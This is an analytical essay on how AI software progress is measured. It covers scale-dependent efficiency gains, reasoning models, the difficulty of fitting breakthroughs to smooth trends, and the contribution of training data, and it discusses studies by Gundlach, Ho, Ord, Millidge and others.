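Anson Ho finds the high estimates suspicious for another reason. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so an improvement of 10x a year implies a millionfold gain in efficiency, yet their designs are fairly similar. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where such gains come from by measuring individual gains one at a time.

In a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, with gains measured at a loss of 5.3, the largest gain came from changing the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range. Moving it to its modern position made training 1.87 times as efficient. Replacing SGD, an older optimiser, with AdamW gave 1.67x, a newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44x, and a newer activation function gave 1.17x. The learning-rate schedule made almost no difference.

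If these gains were independent, their product would equal the total gain. Including the switch from the LSTM to the early Transformer, that product is 21.7x, but when Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern Transformer directly with the LSTM, they found a gain of only 7.9x. For the changes made since the early Transformer, the product is 3.55x and the direct comparison gives 1.33x. They suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine would perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping it in exaggerates how much engines have improved. A forecaster who multiplies together the gains reported in separate papers will exaggerate software progress in the same way.

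They then included other researchers' estimates for changes that are hard to test in small models: 2x for mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only some of the network's parameters, about 3x for better data, and about 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the total to about 76x. Ho and colleagues had estimated a software gain of 22,000x, but they got that figure by extending their trend over nine years and had not observed a gain of even 10,000x.

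### A gain that grows with compute

Most of the missing gain may come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained early and modern Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a curve relating loss to compute for each design. The loss above the floor was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093 for the modern Transformer, −0.089 for the early one and −0.067 for the LSTM. As compute grows, the two Transformers improve at nearly the same rate, while the LSTM falls further behind.

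Let $C_T$ and $C_L$ be the compute that the modern Transformer and the LSTM need to reach the same loss. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$\frac{C_L}{C_T} \propto C_T^{\,0.093/0.067 - 1} \approx C_T^{\,0.39}$$

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute more than doubles its advantage. The advantage was 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 and 29x at a loss of 4.4. At 2017 compute budgets, the estimate is about 77x.

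Gundlach and colleagues identified one other scale-dependent gain. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on making the model larger. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla, that parameters and data should grow about equally. The two recipes give similar results for small runs, but the older one wastes more compute as runs get larger. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the newer recipe gives a gain of 3.7x at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the compute budget they use for 2023, and more than 40x at $10^{25}$ FLOP.

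At the 2023 budget, switching from the LSTM to the early Transformer is worth 352x. Multiplying this by 3.7 for the Chinchilla correction and about 2.6 for everything else gives 3,360x. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where factors add. By contrast, in Ho and colleagues' fit, the Transformer was worth only about 7x, or a fifth of all software progress. Their equation treats gains as the result of time passing when, in the experiments, they came from running one invention at ever larger scales.

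The total of 3,360x is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000x, even though it covers a longer period, starting in 2012 rather than 2014. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better tokenisers, many small innovations or errors in their exponents could explain the gap. An earlier version of the paper extended the calculation to 2025 and gave a total of more than 20,000x, which commentators often quote.

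The exact total deserves little confidence. The evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute is much better than the evidence for its size at frontier scale. The LSTM runs stopped at around $10^{17}$ FLOP, so the result for 2023 extends the curves by about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues held the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed and changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x, which includes Ho and colleagues' figure. Few people have tried to tune large LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, and the Transformer's advantage may be greater on longer ones. The paper also leaves out everything after 2023, including reasoning models.

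### Fast progress and no progress in the same models

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference method. Suppose a developer invents nothing new but trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using the same recipe and about four times as much compute as the year before. Its efficiency then has two correct growth rates. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM. Relative to a dense Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, it stays at 2x, so the growth rate is zero.

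Mixing the two can badly mislead a forecaster. Suppose the requirement is a model as capable as today's recipe would produce with a million times as much compute. If training compute grows 4.1x a year, the historical rate behind the 63% figure, and nobody improves the recipe, the developer will get there in 9.8 years. A forecaster who adds 63% a year for software, the trend measured against LSTMs, will predict 7.3 years. The faster trend is real, but it measures how much better Transformers are than LSTMs, so it doesn't apply to a developer who wasn't going to use an LSTM.

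Forecasters would avoid the mistake if they stated the requirement and the software trend relative to the same method. This is difficult because the historical fits pool different designs. Ho and colleagues used 103 Transformers and 127 models of other kinds.

The result of zero growth relative to dense Transformers depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts designs give a 2x gain at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two papers that contradict this assumption. One estimates a gain of 7x at $10^{22}$ FLOP and the other 20x at $10^{20}$, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute. If either is right, the imaginary developer would appear to make progress against dense Transformers too, and the case for scale dependence would be stronger than Gundlach and colleagues made it.

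### Byrnes's five kinds of progress

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes, who expects superintelligence to come from a different kind of algorithm, drew a more sweeping conclusion from the experiments. He thinks three well-known figures for software progress are similar only by coincidence, because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues found that the training compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that software improves about 4x a year. Another paper by Gundlach's group found that the cost of running a model of fixed quality falls about 3x a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. Tadepalli, by contrast, takes the similarity between the training and running figures as a reason to pool them.

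Byrnes divides progress into five kinds. The first is improvement in the core learning algorithm, which Byrnes puts at less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The second is techniques that let models handle long texts, whose value Byrnes can't estimate. The third is engineering work that makes training run well on particular chips. It can save a lot of money, but the savings are limited because a chip can't be more than 100% busy. The fourth is better data, including distillation, which Byrnes thinks explains most of the fall in running costs. The fifth is changes such as reasoning and image input, which add abilities and are hard to express as savings in compute.

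Amodei's figure of 4x a year would compound to 16,000x over seven years, which Byrnes finds implausible. He suspects that some of it is double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, the share of chip capacity it uses falls from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then bring the share back up to 60%. The company might call this a 1.5x gain in software. But an outsider who assumed that the new chips would be used as fully as the old ones has already counted it as growth in compute. A forecast that multiplied the two numbers would count the same gain twice.

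As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2's performance for about $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019, a 600-fold saving in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed 6x, better learning algorithms 5x, engineering 2.5x and better data 8x. Without the hardware, the saving is 100-fold, or about 1.9x a year. Better learning algorithms alone account for an improvement of only 26% a year. But Byrnes chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that the account is possible. Byrnes also admits to having no experience of training language models.

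One commenter argued that Byrnes had missed most of the field's inventions. Gundlach and colleagues had tested about half a dozen changes, but the commenter put the true number above 40 and listed 15 from recent Chinese models, including the optimiser Muon, said to be worth about 2x by itself. This is a fair objection to Byrnes, whose account runs to the present and who raised the estimate for the core algorithm to 10x after such comments. It is a weaker objection to Gundlach and colleagues' experiments because, according to one of the paper's authors, most of these inventions came after 2023, outside the period that both their paper and Ho and colleagues' covered.

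The commenter also pointed to Gopher, a DeepMind model family from 2021, which used about a tenth as much compute as two families from 2023 to reach the same score on a test of common sense. Byrnes answered that Gopher had much better data, including about 20 times as much text from books. The example shows that training recipes can differ tenfold in efficiency, but it isn't evidence of progress over time, because the older model was more efficient.

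A different commenter defended Ho and colleagues' method, arguing that their data include models from different years with similar amounts of compute, so the fit should have shown no progress if the later ones were no better. That is right in principle, but later models were usually also larger, so the data contain few clean comparisons. The commenter agreed that this made the results very noisy.

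### If training compute stops growing

Assuming steady software gains does a forecast little harm as long as training compute keeps growing at its old rate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, multiplies the trends in hardware, spending and software and estimates that effective compute grows about 10x a year. If larger training runs caused part of the software trend, that part will continue as long as the runs keep getting larger, though the forecaster has the wrong explanation for it.

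The assumption fails when compute slows down. Forethought used the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results to compare software progress from 2017 to 2025 with and without compute growth. With compute growing as it did, software efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling every 7 months (about 3.3x a year). With compute fixed at $10^{18}$ FLOP, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling every 13 months (about 1.9x a year). Even 1.9x is generous as a forecast, because nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from a single invention, the switch to the Transformer. Forecasters can't count on another such invention arriving in time to sustain that rate.

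*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme case. Suppose capability is

$$\min(A, T) \times T$$

where $A$ is the state of software and $T$ is training compute. Better software then helps only up to the point where $A$ equals $T$. If $T$ stays fixed, capability stops at $T^2$ however many researchers, human or AI, continue to improve $A$. Nobody claims that the real relation is this strict, but it shows how a long record of rapid software progress could be compatible with almost none after compute stops growing.

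In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's model, software progress also slows when compute growth slows, but the cause is that fewer experiments yield fewer discoveries. If gains depend on scale, the discoveries researchers have already made also stop growing in value. Both effects could operate at once, and a slowdown in chips would then delay advanced AI by more than either effect would alone.

Forethought leaves open the possibility that software could improve quickly without more compute. If each level of compute makes a new set of algorithms worthwhile, past progress is weak evidence of how many useful ones exist at the next level. An AI research effort that began at $10^{32}$ FLOP might find improvements that nobody could have noticed at $10^{27}$. Scale also makes good ideas easier to recognise, since even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM today. So scale dependence lowers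 the best guess for software progress at fixed compute, but makes that guess less certain. It is the main reason Anson Ho has grown more doubtful that AI could accelerate software progress without more chips, though Ho doesn't rule it out.

The same uncertainty affects proposals to limit AI by capping the size of training runs. One draft international agreement would cap runs at $10^{24}$ FLOP and also restrict research on algorithms, because it assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3x a year. If most of that fall depends on larger runs, the cap would stay effective for longer and the research restrictions would be less necessary. Forethought argues that the same dependence would weaken plans that let training runs grow while holding algorithms back, since larger runs would keep making new algorithms easier to find.

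Scale dependence can't explain all of the gain. According to Anson Ho's essay, capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more naturally. More experiments would help to separate the two explanations, and they needn't be very expensive. At full speed, one H100 performs $10^{21}$ FLOP in about 12 days. Training an LSTM and a Transformer at that scale would take longer in practice, and tuning them fairly would take many runs, but the results would cut the extrapolation to the 2023 budget from five orders of magnitude to about one.

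## Whether conceptual breakthroughs fit a smooth efficiency trend

An efficiency gain that grows with compute still has a definite size at each scale, even if nobody can afford to measure it. But some breakthroughs may have no such size, because the old method couldn't have matched the new one with any amount of compute. Reasoning models, the biggest recent change in method, may partly be this kind of breakthrough.

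### Savings, steeper slopes and higher ceilings

A breakthrough can reduce the compute needed for something AI already does, make capability rise faster with compute, or raise the limit on what AI can do with any amount of compute. Only the first is equivalent to multiplying compute by a fixed factor, because it reduces the compute needed by the same proportion at every level of capability.

Suppose a new method's score on some test rises more steeply with compute than an old method's. Both score 40 points at $10^{24}$ FLOP, but each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points for the new method and 10 for the old. At $10^{26}$ FLOP the new method scores 70, which the old method would need $10^{27}$ FLOP to match. At $10^{28}$ FLOP it scores 100, which the old method would need $10^{30}$ FLOP to match. The efficiency gain has grown from 10x to 100x with no further invention.

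Suppose a new method has a higher ceiling than the old one. The old method's scores level off at 60, and each tenfold increase in compute halves the remaining distance, so they run 40, 50, 55 and so on. The new method's scores approach 80 in the same way, so they run 40, 60, 70 and so on.

| Compute with new method (FLOP) | Score | Old method needs (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ | 40 | $10^{24}$ | 1x |
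| $3.2 \times 10^{24}$ | 51.7 | $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ | 6x |
| $7.9 \times 10^{24}$ | 58.6 | $6.3 \times 10^{27}$ | 800x |
| $10^{25}$ | 60 | no amount is enough | infinite |

The new model gains only eight points between the second row and the last. The multiplier rises sharply because the old method's curve is nearly flat there, so its size mostly reflects how badly the old method does.

Effective compute can measure a breakthrough only if the reference method could reach the new capability at some budget. A defender therefore can't assume that effective compute rises by definition whenever capability does. If the target is a score of 70 and the old method can't reach it at any budget, the requirement $T$, stated in units of the old method, is infinite. The software factor also becomes infinite once somebody finds a new method that reaches 70, so comparing it with $T$ gives no date.

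Even without a ceiling, whether a breakthrough fits a smooth trend can depend on the choice of units. If each doubling of compute in a new paradigm added as much capability as a thousandfold increase adds today, three doublings of training compute would increase effective compute a billionfold in old units but eightfold in new ones. Someone tracking progress in the new units would report a modest trend while capabilities were advancing faster than ever before.

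### An early warning from OpenAI

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI raised this problem about their own measure. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. They also made an early estimate of the growth in effective compute between 2012 and 2018, multiplying a 300,000-fold increase in the training compute of the largest experiments by a 25-fold improvement in efficiency to get a 7.5-million-fold increase.

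They thought the factor of 25 was probably too low. It covers only progress after AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's own contribution, and nobody knows how much compute an earlier system would have needed to do as well. They suggested that scaling up DQN, which had learned to play video games, to the Go-playing level of DeepMind's AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. New capabilities of this kind might add a factor of 100 or more to the measured progress. Using brute-force search as the baseline would yield "an astronomical number that might not have much meaning". In such cases they advised looking at the whole curve of performance against compute.

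In their experiments, VGG-11, a network from 2014, reached a higher final accuracy than AlexNet but needed more compute to reach any accuracy that both could achieve. Its efficiency multiplier at AlexNet's level was therefore below 1, so this improvement in accuracy would appear as a decline in an efficiency trend.

### How reasoning models came out at tenfold

To make a reasoning model, a developer takes a pretrained language model and applies reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths exercises or coding tasks with tests. The model writes out many attempts, and training makes the kind of working that led to correct answers more likely. This improves the working and also lets the model benefit from writing much more of it before it answers. Each extra token takes compute at run time, so an answer with 30 times as much working needs roughly 30 times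 as much run-time compute.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models against pretraining compute. They then found the compute at which the curve reaches the score of o1, the first reasoning model, and divided it by the compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. On a test of PhD-level science questions, the gain was about 9x. Estimates from other tests and a pair of Anthropic models ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of 10x. The gain probably required less than 20% more training compute.

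The method can't detect whether reasoning raises the highest score models can reach, because the fitted curve assumes that larger models without reasoning would eventually match o1's score. Near the top of an S-curve, a small error in the score also produces a large error in estimated compute. Ho and Berg acknowledge that a very large gain may refer to a training run that is "purely fictional", since there isn't enough text for a run that size.

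The gain also varies by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks examined showed essentially no improvement, and OpenAI reportedly found little gain in personal writing. Averaging these results into a single factor of ten would overstate the gain for some tasks and understate it for mathematics.

### Compute that users pay for

The equation $Y = F(AC)$ has no term for the compute a model uses when it runs. A forecaster who keeps this equation has to include the benefit of longer thinking in $A$, the software factor. The value of $A$ then depends on how many tokens the user allows, because the same model does better with more.

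Most of the benefit seems to come from longer thinking rather than training. Ho and Berg had attributed about half the gain to each, by comparing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode off and on. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that even with the mode off, the model wrote about twice as much as its predecessor. Comparing answers of equal length, Ord found that training added 6 percentage points on a set of competition maths problems, and that answers up to 30 times as long added another 28. Longer thinking therefore accounted for 82% of the improvement on that test, and for 63% and 92% on two others. These figures come from one pair of models, and Anthropic hasn't confirmed that the newer model was built on the older one.

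One repair is to add run-time compute to the formula with an exchange rate:

$$\text{effective compute} = A \times C \times R^{\gamma}$$

where $R$ is how many times longer the model thinks. In Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, a thousandfold increase in run-time compute is worth roughly a hundredfold increase in training compute, which makes $\gamma$ about 2/3. Thinking 30 times as long is then worth 9.7x, nearly all of Ho and Berg's estimate. GATE's example, in which 100 times the run-time compute is worth 10 times the training compute, makes $\gamma$ 1/2 and the gain 5.5x.

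But an exchange rate applies only if the model can use the extra time. GPT-4o levels off at tasks of about ten minutes however many tokens it uses, while GPT-5 gets past two hours. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, agrees that reinforcement learning has made tasks possible that were previously out of reach with any amount of run-time compute. Neither a larger $A$ nor a fixed $\gamma$ can represent this part of the breakthrough, which raises the limit on what models can do however long they run.

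Putting longer thinking into $A$ also hides the fact that it takes more compute every time the model is used, whereas a better training method adds nothing to the compute needed to run the model. That matters for the feedback loop in which AI does research, because chips that must produce 30 times as much text per AI researcher can run only a thirtieth as many researchers. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given capability falls very roughly 5–10x a year, so a 30-fold increase would be offset in one and a half to two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a similar fall in prices, but also found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had only been possible with costlier models. Both can be true because the newest capabilities are always among the most expensive.

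### A jump, a faster trend, or both

A breakthrough that only saved compute would raise capability once and leave the rate of progress unchanged. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight kinds of curve predicted later results on four measures of capability. On three of them, the best predictor was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, where models write code with only five attempts and no outside tools, a single line fitted best. The three measures that accelerated are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

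Time horizons show the change too. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), they double every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days from 2024 onwards. With METR's older set of tasks, the recent figure was 109 days. Some of this speed-up may come from how horizons are measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through that easier range between GPT-4, with a horizon of under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of an hour. This can't explain all of the speed-up, because in the nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon of Anthropic's best model rose from 60 minutes to 320, a doubling time of under four months, although both estimates have wide error bars.

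Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured the time horizons of models that must answer without writing out any reasoning. These horizons double about half as fast as they do when models can reason in writing, and the two trends separate after GPT-4. So models kept improving without written reasoning, and written reasoning added to that progress.

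According to Ord, the breakthrough sped up the trend instead of raising it once because developers could scale up a new kind of compute, reinforcement learning, from almost nothing. Ord estimates that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute is worth only about as much as a twofold increase in pretraining compute. But if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In October 2025 Ord expected the gains from small increases in total compute to end soon, and *METR time horizons now 10x year* likewise predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

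Epoch AI objected that Ord had read the slopes off a few points on charts, one of which had no numbers on its compute axis. It also cited experiments in which a newer reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as fast with compute as an older one. If that holds at large scale, the slope has become steeper since the breakthrough.

The slowdown hasn't appeared. Anthropic's doubled pace, which METR credits mostly to AI, dates from October 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested in November 2026 that Anthropic may instead have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025, but neither company has sped up twice.

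Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers another reading, in which there was a single step up at Anthropic's Mythos model and the rate of progress did not change. Mowshowitz thinks this reading is consistent with the public models alone but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes part of the recent speed-up to progress becoming easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, rather than to more research effort.

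These explanations lead to different forecasts, because the effect of a late-arriving breakthrough runs out while a feedback loop grows stronger. The AI Futures Project's model includes such a loop but no sudden breakthroughs. According to Lifland and colleagues, even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one METR's estimate implies. The model's loop might equally have been too weak, so the miss doesn't show that a sudden breakthrough occurred.

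### The case for treating progress as smooth

Defenders of a smooth trend usually argue that software improves through many small innovations, so individual surprises average out. Katja Grace, whom Hernandez and Brown cite, found that progress in chess, Go and several other kinds of computation looked fairly smooth on a scale of years. The steadiest record is in optimisation software, where commercial solvers doubled in speed about every 13 months for 21 years on a set of 1,892 problems from industry and academia, with the hardware held fixed.

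Hernandez and Brown attribute part of that smoothness to adding up many problems of different difficulty. A new technique might transform 50 of them and do nothing for the other 1,842. An AI's general capability is a similar sum, which is a reason to expect smoother progress on broad indices than on any one ability.

The benchmark's time limit also hid breakthroughs. Each solver had at most 30,000 seconds per problem, and if it hadn't finished by then, its time was recorded as 30,000 seconds. When a later version took 30 seconds to solve a problem that the old one could never have solved, the recorded speed-up was only 1,000x.

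The 44-fold efficiency gain over AlexNet was uneven. It came from five record-setting networks in seven years, and the first, GoogLeNet, supplied a factor of 4.3, or 39% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The gain may be even more concentrated in language models, since Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain they could explain to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction.

A second defence is that breakthroughs do cause jumps, but the jumps are small compared with the growth in effective compute still needed. If effective compute grows 15x a year, a tenfold breakthrough brings the forecast date forward by about ten months. That is minor when the amount needed is uncertain by many orders of magnitude, but not when the forecast is for full automation of research next year.

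In Bio Anchors, Cotra assumes that software efficiency improves at a steady rate, with no jumps. Cotra set this rate below the measured one. One reason, according to Epoch AI, was that researchers may make the fastest progress on whatever they can easily measure. Hernandez and Brown's correction for new capabilities would have raised the rate.

A model that assumes a smooth efficiency trend can account for the chance of a great breakthrough only through its wide spread of possible compute requirements. This is a poor substitute because each year without transformative AI rules out some of the low requirements and shrinks their share of the forecast, even though the chance that somebody has a decisive idea the next year need not shrink.

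### Giving breakthroughs a rate and a size

A forecaster can put jumps into the software factor directly:

$$\log_{10} A(t) = gt + \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} J_i$$

Here $g$ is routine progress in orders of magnitude a year, $N(t)$ is the number of breakthroughs by year $t$, and $J_i$ is the size of the $i$-th breakthrough. Breakthroughs arrive at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, so average yearly progress is $g$ plus $\lambda$ times the average breakthrough size.

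Suppose again that the requirement is a million times today's effective compute and that training compute grows 5x a year. If routine software progress is 2x a year, the wait without any breakthrough is six years. Breakthroughs might be worth 10x each and come every six years on average, or be worth 1,000x each and come every 18. Either way, software improves about 3x a year on average, and a smooth forecast at that rate gives a wait of 5.1 years.

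| Software progress | Within 3 years | Within 4 years | Within 5 years | Within 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, about 3x a year | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 10x jump every 6 years | 1% | 14% | 57% | 100% |
| 1,000x jump every 18 years | 15% | 20% | 24% | 100% |

With the smaller jumps, the median arrival time is five years, which is close to the smooth forecast, so the defenders of smoothness are nearly right in this case. With the larger jumps, the median is six years, but the chance of arrival within three years rises to 15%. A forecaster who knows only the average rate can't distinguish between these cases.

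The record is too short to show whether conceptual breakthroughs fit a smooth efficiency trend. If the Transformer and reasoning models are the only two breakthroughs in the 14 years since AlexNet, the best estimate is one every seven years, but the 95% interval runs from one every two years to one every 58. Counting Chinchilla or mixture-of-experts designs as breakthroughs would raise the estimated rate. The sizes of the breakthroughs are also uncertain, since Ho and Berg's range for reasoning alone covers two orders of magnitude.

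This model still treats every breakthrough as a reduction in the compute required. If a breakthrough also makes the trend steeper, the model needs a new value of $k$ from that date. If current methods might have a ceiling below the target, the forecaster has to add the probability that they do. Suppose that probability is 30%, and that if there is a ceiling, the missing idea has a 10% chance of being found each year. If compute is sufficient after six years, the chance of having reached the target by then is 70% plus 30% times 47%, or 84%. Six years later it is 92%. More chips would reduce the remaining 8% only if they helped someone find the idea.

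Yudkowsky would say that nobody knows the 30% or the 10%, and that neither can be estimated from historical trends. Experiments could reduce the uncertainty about the 30%. A laboratory could train a series of increasingly large models without reinforcement learning, let each use as much run-time compute as it can, and see whether their scores on hard tasks keep rising towards those of reasoning models or level off below them.

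## Whether data is a separate driver of capability

While researchers were inventing the Transformer and reasoning models, developers were changing their training data. Early language models trained on lightly filtered web pages. Current ones also train on heavily filtered text, answers from paid experts and text generated by other models. If better data explains much of what forecasters call software progress, that progress can continue only as long as developers keep finding or making better data.

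### How data enters a forecast

Training compute depends on the number of tokens a model trains on, but not on their quality. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, whether the tokens come from textbooks or from spam. If the developer replaces the spam with textbooks and the model gets better, training compute doesn't change, so a forecaster attributes the improvement to the software factor, $A$.

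Anyone who projects growth in training compute, $C$, is also projecting growth in the number of training tokens, $D$. If training compute grows 5x a year and developers enlarge models and datasets in equal proportion, as the Chinchilla result recommends, datasets have to grow about 2.2x a year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, puts the recent growth rate of datasets at 2.7x a year. A forecaster could not tell from effective compute, $AC$, that the text was running out.

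### Millidge's case for a third term

In an August 2025 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that forecasters should split progress into compute, algorithms and data, and that most of what they call algorithmic progress is better data. Millidge considers few recent algorithmic changes important. The main one is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and even that depends heavily on having the right problems.

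Millidge's essay mainly compares two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3. Millidge considers their architecture and training setup practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3's training data also included vast amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions. Millidge estimates that matching Qwen3 with more of Llama 2's data would take many orders of magnitude more compute. Microsoft's Phi models, trained largely on synthetic text in the style of textbooks, also improved a lot without getting bigger.

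Millidge also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had annual revenue of around a billion dollars. Laboratories pay doctors and people with PhDs to write questions and worked answers, and buy task environments, such as working copies of Amazon's or Airbnb's website for training models to use a browser.

None of this isolates the effect of data quality. Qwen3's dataset is also bigger than Llama 2's, and training on more tokens takes more compute. The spending shows that companies think data matters, but not how much capability they get for the money. Millidge admits that the essay relies on experience in the field and offers no detailed evidence. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, finds it plausible that data explains most software progress, but isn't convinced that the numbers support this. Some studies that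 tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found extremely fast progress.

The size of the data effect also depends on the test. Millidge compares a current model to a child whose parents have drilled it for an exam since birth. Llama 2 would probably beat Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark measures that. So part of the measured gain comes from training data that more closely matches the benchmarks.

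This affects published estimates of software progress. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 3x a year is based on loss on ordinary text, and training on a million synthetic maths problems might hardly improve that loss. Estimates based on benchmark scores would capture more of the benefit, which may be one reason they tend to be higher. Gundlach and colleagues also measured loss in their experiments. One of them said in a forum discussion of Millidge's essay that the results therefore can't show how much data has contributed to capabilities more broadly.

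Millidge proposed a direct test: fix the compute, then train a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe on 2022 data and on 2025 data.

### Old and new recipes on old and new data

Patel, who had interviewed Sutskever, published an experiment of this kind with Han in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one open training recipe and one public training corpus. The oldest pair was the GPT-2 recipe and OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest was the OLMo-2 recipe and UltraFineWeb, which its makers had filtered much more cleverly from a far larger scrape of the web.

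They trained models with five compute budgets between $10^{17}$ and $10^{19}$ FLOP, and at each budget they varied the model's size to find the best split between parameters and tokens. They compared the models by a combined score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, because loss would have favored models whose training data resembled the test text.

The multiplier converts differences in score into compute. It is the budget at which the 2019 corpus reached a given score, divided by the smallest budget at which a later corpus reached the same score. At $10^{19}$ FLOP the multiplier for the 2025 corpus was 12.0, so the 2025 corpus needed about $8 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP to match the 2019 corpus. The same calculation for the recipes gave 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data supplied about two-thirds of the gain.

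Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at about $3 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. A formula that adds one number for the recipe and another for the corpus explains 88% of the variation in scores. A better corpus therefore adds roughly as many points to an old recipe as to a new one. The other 12% is interaction and noise, which they couldn't separate because they ran each combination only once.

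But gains that add up in points don't necessarily multiply when measured in compute. The product of the two multipliers, 12.0 and 3.7, is 44, but switching from the 2019 pair of data and recipe to the 2025 pair improved efficiency by only about 15x over the six years, or 1.57x a year. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap among changes to the Transformer. This overlap makes the split between data and recipes less certain than it appears from the two multipliers.

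The experiment supports Millidge's claim for pretraining, at a scale 50 million times smaller than Grok 4's training run. Patel and Han themselves doubt that the split would hold at the frontier. Many recipe changes since 2019, such as mixture-of-experts designs and techniques for stable training, stop large runs from failing or let them use more chips, but bring little or no benefit in a small run. A small model also has little capacity to waste on bad text, so it gains more than a large one from a cleaner corpus.

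The choice of benchmarks also affected the result. The Pile, a corpus that draws on 22 sources including scientific papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The benchmarks mostly test web-style English prose, so much of the Pile's variety didn't help. A coding test might have reversed the ranking. The experiment also left out post-training, synthetic data and new material from human experts, which include most of what Millidge thinks has mattered lately.

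### When filtering stops helping

There is direct evidence that filtering, one kind of data improvement, loses value with scale. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public web archive. The loosest filter kept about half the text and the strictest kept 2.1%. They trained models of different sizes on each version for as many passes as seemed useful.

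The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough compute, provided that the model had at least 330 million parameters. Mohri and colleagues also added documents whose words they had shuffled into random order. Small models got worse, but larger ones, after long enough training, usually did better than without the shuffled text. Apparently a large model can learn something from which words occur together and keep the random word order from harming what it learns from the other documents.

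Filtering discards text, which does little harm when the developer has only enough compute to train on a fraction of the available text. As compute grows, the developer has to repeat the filtered text more often, and the discarded text becomes more useful than another repetition. The compute-equivalent gain from filtering therefore shrinks as compute grows and eventually falls below 1, whereas the gain from the Transformer increases with compute.

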